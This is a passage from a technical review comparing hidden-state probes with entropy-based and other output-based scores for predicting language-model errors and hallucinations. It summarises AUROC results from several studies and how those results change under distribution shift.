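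As in image classifiers with fewer features than classes, any linear probe on $h$ is then also a linear function of the logits. If such a probe predicts errors better than entropy does, the logits contain information about errors that entropy discards. Entropy reduces some 150,000 probabilities to one number and ignores which tokens they belong to. If a model is often wrong about dates and usually right about capital cities, a probe can learn to predict more errors on dates even when the entropy is the same.

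Sampling also discards the probabilities the model assigned to each token. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.55 and "Lyon" has 0.45, the sampled token may be "Paris", and the text would then look the same as if "Paris" had a probability of 0.99.

The last hidden state may also lack information that earlier layers or positions held. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that reading only the last token at two fixed layers can miss information from earlier in the text that predicts the outcome. But *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites a result that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same hidden state. The last state may therefore still identify the whole prompt, with the relevant part only becoming harder for a simple probe to read in later layers.

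### Doubt about wording and doubt about the answer

*Token entropy* is the Shannon entropy of the next-token probabilities. The following invented examples show why it can be misleading. The last column gives the entropy over the possible answers, regardless of how the model words them:

| Question | Next-token probabilities | Token entropy | Entropy over answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | "Paris" 0.5, "It" 0.25, "The" 0.25 | 1.04 | 0 |
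| Birthplace of an obscure chemist | "Naples" 0.5, "Rome" 0.25, "Berlin" 0.25 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| The same birthplace, in a full sentence | "She" 0.98, "The" 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

In the first row, every opening leads to Paris, so the token entropy reflects only uncertainty about wording. The second row has the same token entropy, but each token starts a different answer. In the third row, the model almost always starts with "She", and uncertainty about the city appears only several tokens later.

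*Semantic entropy* separates the two kinds of doubt. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. Their method samples about ten answers to the same question. A second language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and answers that do so form a group $C$ with one meaning. The method adds up the probabilities of the answers $s$ in each group and computes the entropy over groups:

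$$p(C \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x), \qquad H = -\sum_C p(C \mid x) \log p(C \mid x)$$

A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the generated text. Ten differently worded answers that all mean Paris give an entropy of 0. If five answers mean Naples, three mean Rome and two mean Berlin, the entropy is 1.03.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790. Ordinary entropy, computed from the probabilities of whole answers without grouping them, scored 0.691, and a linear probe on the last hidden state scored 0.687. Both entropies used the same number of sampled answers, so the gain of about 0.10 over ordinary entropy came from grouping the answers by meaning. The comparison with the probe is unequal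 because the probe needed labelled answers for training, while semantic entropy needed ten extra answers per question and a second model.

This is good evidence that outputs can contain useful information even when ordinary entropy performs poorly. But semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception from its training data. It can also group answers incorrectly. In one example, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and flagged a correct answer.

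*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a way to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that the underlying probabilities can be highly sensitive to small changes in the model, so a single entropy value may be less reliable than it looks.

### Predicting success before the answer

A probe can make a prediction before the model has written anything. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, gave several models mathematics questions and recorded whether the most common of five sampled answers was correct. They trained linear probes to predict this from a hidden state at the end of the prompt. For comparison, they trained one classifier on the words in the question and another on its length. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for how much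 it reasons before answering. The last three columns are AUROCs averaged over the datasets MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025:

| Model | Accuracy on MATH | Probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.3% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
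| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes success harder to predict from the prompt. This is plausible, because the outcome then depends more on steps the model has not yet taken. But the drop from 0.78 to 0.64 overstates the effect. On MATH, with 5,000 test questions, the probe's AUROC was about 0.85 at all three reasoning settings. On AIME 2025, it fell from 0.73 to 0.38, but at the high setting the model got 28 of the 30 questions right, so the 0.38 depends entirely on how the probe ranked two failures. A separate set of 2,975 competition questions gives better evidence of a decline, from 0.79 to 0.69.

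The table contains no output-based score, so it can't show that the probes' predictions contain information that entropy lacks. The only comparison with an output-based score is in an experiment on *routing*, which means choosing one of several models to answer each question. One router used the probes' predictions and the cost of each model, and the other used the entropy of five answers sampled from each model. The entropy router was more accurate on GSM8K (95.8% against 94.5%), the probe router was slightly more accurate on MATH (up to 93.1% against 92.4%), and both reached 93.3% on AIME.

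The probes' clear advantage was cost. The entropy router cost between two and eleven times as much as the probe router at its most accurate, because every model had to answer every question five times before the router could choose. But the probes were trained on labelled answers from thousands of questions, which the entropy router did not need.

Probes can also succeed by measuring a simple property of the question, such as its length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model would solve a programming task. To control for this, it subtracted the linear effect of length from each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state before training a probe.

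*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states predict the correctness of its eventual answer better than the text it has already written. On 412 responses that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for simple properties of the text. But the probe did not outperform every method based on the text, so part of the gap came from choosing weak text features.

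### A geometric signal in mathematical prompts

Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, tested a distance-based score that needs no examples of failure. Du wrote pairs of similar prompts, one answerable and one not. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the next prime number after 29 and the second asks for the next prime after the largest prime. To compute a prompt's score, Du averages the last layer's hidden states over its tokens, subtracts the average over all prompts, and measures the cosine distance to the average for answerable prompts of the same type.

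Du compared this distance with disagreement among five sampled answers and with a search for words such as "undefined" in the answer. These are the ranges of AUROC for Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B:

| Prompts | Pairs | Distance | Disagreement | Refusal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.30–0.62 | 0.63–0.73 |
| Python code | 30 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.37–0.50 | 0.63–0.85 |
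| Facts | 10 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.00–0.47 | 0.55–0.75 |

The distances somewhat overstate the separation between answerable and unanswerable prompts. Each answerable prompt contributes to the average that Du compares it with, which brings it closer to that average even if answerability has no effect. Du's significance test accounts for this by shuffling the labels and recomputing the average. For mathematics, shuffled labels almost never produced a gap as large as the real one. For facts, they did so between 36% and 57% of the time, so the AUROCs of about 0.7 are not evidence of a signal. The code result was significant for only one of the three models.

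Du argues that ten pairs were enough for the factual test because an earlier test with ten mathematical pairs had found an effect. Finding no effect in the factual test makes an equally large one unlikely, but ten pairs could easily be too few to detect a smaller one.

In a test with 20 pairs of mathematical prompts, the unanswerable prompts lay farther from the answerable average than the answerable prompts did. The gap in average distance peaked at about 1.0 near the input, between layers 2 and 5, and fell to less than half of that by the last layer. It narrowed because the answerable prompts moved away from their average, while the unanswerable prompts stayed far from it. This fits the idea that later layers make some signals harder to read, but Du reports only the gap for each layer, not the AUROC, so the results don't show how much worse a detector would perform in later layers.

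An early signal may also reflect unusual wording. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable mathematical prompts were closer to the average factual prompt than to the average mathematical one. Some of them, such as one asking how many moons Jupiter currently has, read like factual questions. Du acknowledges that wording could explain part of the result.

Du did not test token entropy or semantic entropy. Disagreement did badly on mathematics because the models often repeated the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy would miss those errors too, although it might do better when answers differ in wording but not in meaning.

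### Probes and output scores on the same answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, made a more direct comparison, with four models and ten datasets. They also varied the position at which each detector read the model. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the token that matters is "Hartford", not the last one. These are AUROCs for detecting wrong answers. WinoBias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns:

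| Detector | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, WinoBias | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, WinoBias | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Lowest logit score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

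The probe on the answer was best in every column. But the logit score beat the probe on the last token in two columns, so choosing the right token position can matter as much as access to hidden states. Finding the answer within the sentence required another language model.

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled answers from the same dataset and the other detectors were not. This could explain much of the gap on WinoBias. If a model's errors follow stereotypes, a probe can learn to recognise sentences that contradict a stereotype, even if the model is equally confident about every sentence. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports large gains over token entropy and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, but its comparison has the same imbalance.

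### Whether the advantage survives on new data

A probe may learn to recognise something particular to its training set, which makes labels less useful when the data changes. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that should agree with a supplied document. Llama 2 7B made unsupported claims in 86% of its answers to one task, turning structured data into prose, compared with about half in the other two tasks. A rule that flagged every answer to the first task, without reading any hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.71, while published detectors based on hidden states or attention had between 0.70 and 0.75.

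A plain linear probe did better on the full dataset, with an AUROC of 0.80, but scored only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied it to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, its score fell to 0.51. The other detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. These results undermine the claim that the probes had found a general signal of error, but they don't show that an output-based score would have done better.

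Azizian and colleagues looked for a geometric reason by training probes for correctness on seven datasets and comparing the probes' directions in the hidden space. Probes transferred fairly well between similar sets of factual questions, but poorly to biology or mathematics. Training on all the other datasets together did not fix the poor transfer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. That term is too strong for pairs near the limit, which are only about 60 degrees apart. Probes with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

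A probe can fail to transfer even between datasets in the same subject. For GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on MATH when trained on MATH, but 0.54 when trained on GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the AUROC fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.79.

Orgad and colleagues compared probes with output-based scores on new tasks. The probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that need different skills, the probes were no better than scores computed from the logits, and sometimes worse.

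Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found a similar pattern for code. They asked two models to write programs and then to judge, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each program was correct. The detectors had to predict whether that verdict was right. Confidence is the probability of the verdict, much like MSP. The probe is a linear classifier on one hidden state:

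| Training and test data | Qwen3-Coder, confidence | Qwen3-Coder, probe | gpt-oss, confidence | gpt-oss, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, no shift | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.569 | 0.829 |
| BigCodeBench, no shift | 0.555 | 0.639 | 0.597 | 0.507 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.598 | 0.478 |
| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.669 | 0.516 | 0.544 | 0.476 |
| Same programming language | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.542 | 0.774 |
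| New programming language | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.668 |

Without a shift, the probe outperformed confidence in five of six comparisons. When the benchmark changed, confidence did better in all four comparisons, although it was often not much better than chance. When only the programming language changed, the probe dropped about ten points but still did better than confidence on average. The change of benchmark was probably the larger shift, because LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles and BigCodeBench of practical tasks that use software libraries.

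Campos and colleagues also compared verdicts on different programs for the same problem. In this comparison, the trained detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder in a new language. Much of the detectors' success therefore came from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts are often wrong, rather than from recognising individual wrong verdicts.

Campos and colleagues found six directions in the hidden state that control whether the model answers "Yes" or "No", then trained a probe on those alone. On Qwen3-Coder in a new language, this probe lost less performance than the ordinary probe, with an AUROC of 0.728 against 0.668. On gpt-oss it did slightly worse, so the improvement may depend on the model.

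Probes also lost their advantage in other recent tests. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), a hidden-state probe fell from 0.87 on familiar data to 0.62 on new data. A score based on the entropy of attention heads, the parts of the model that combine information from different tokens, fell from 0.87 to 0.74, and reached 0.74 without any trained probe. That score also uses the model's internals, so the problem may lie less in internal signals than in how a probe learns from labels. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for probes over entropy, log-probability or self-consistency in detecting models' errors in using software tools.

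Moving a probe to another model is even harder. In *CHORD* (2026), the accuracy of trained detectors fell to nearly chance when they were applied directly to the hidden states of a different model of similar size. This is unsurprising, because ordinary training doesn't make a given direction mean the same thing in two models. Entropy, by contrast, has the same definition in every model, although its usual values can differ.

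Probes did best on new tasks when trained to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict from one hidden state whether ten sampled answers would have high semantic entropy. Training requires sampled answers but no correctness labels. On familiar data, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new tasks, their AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and answer length. Measuring semantic entropy directly still worked better but took about ten times as much computation.

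Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it, so a probe trained to predict correctness may learn which topics in its training set are difficult. Their own probes, which predict semantic entropy, could also use shortcuts. These probes did unusually well on a set of biology questions, probably because many of those were yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings. For longer answers, intermediate layers often gave better predictions than the last layer. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the last layer's role in choosing the next token, which often depends more on grammar than on whether the answer is right.
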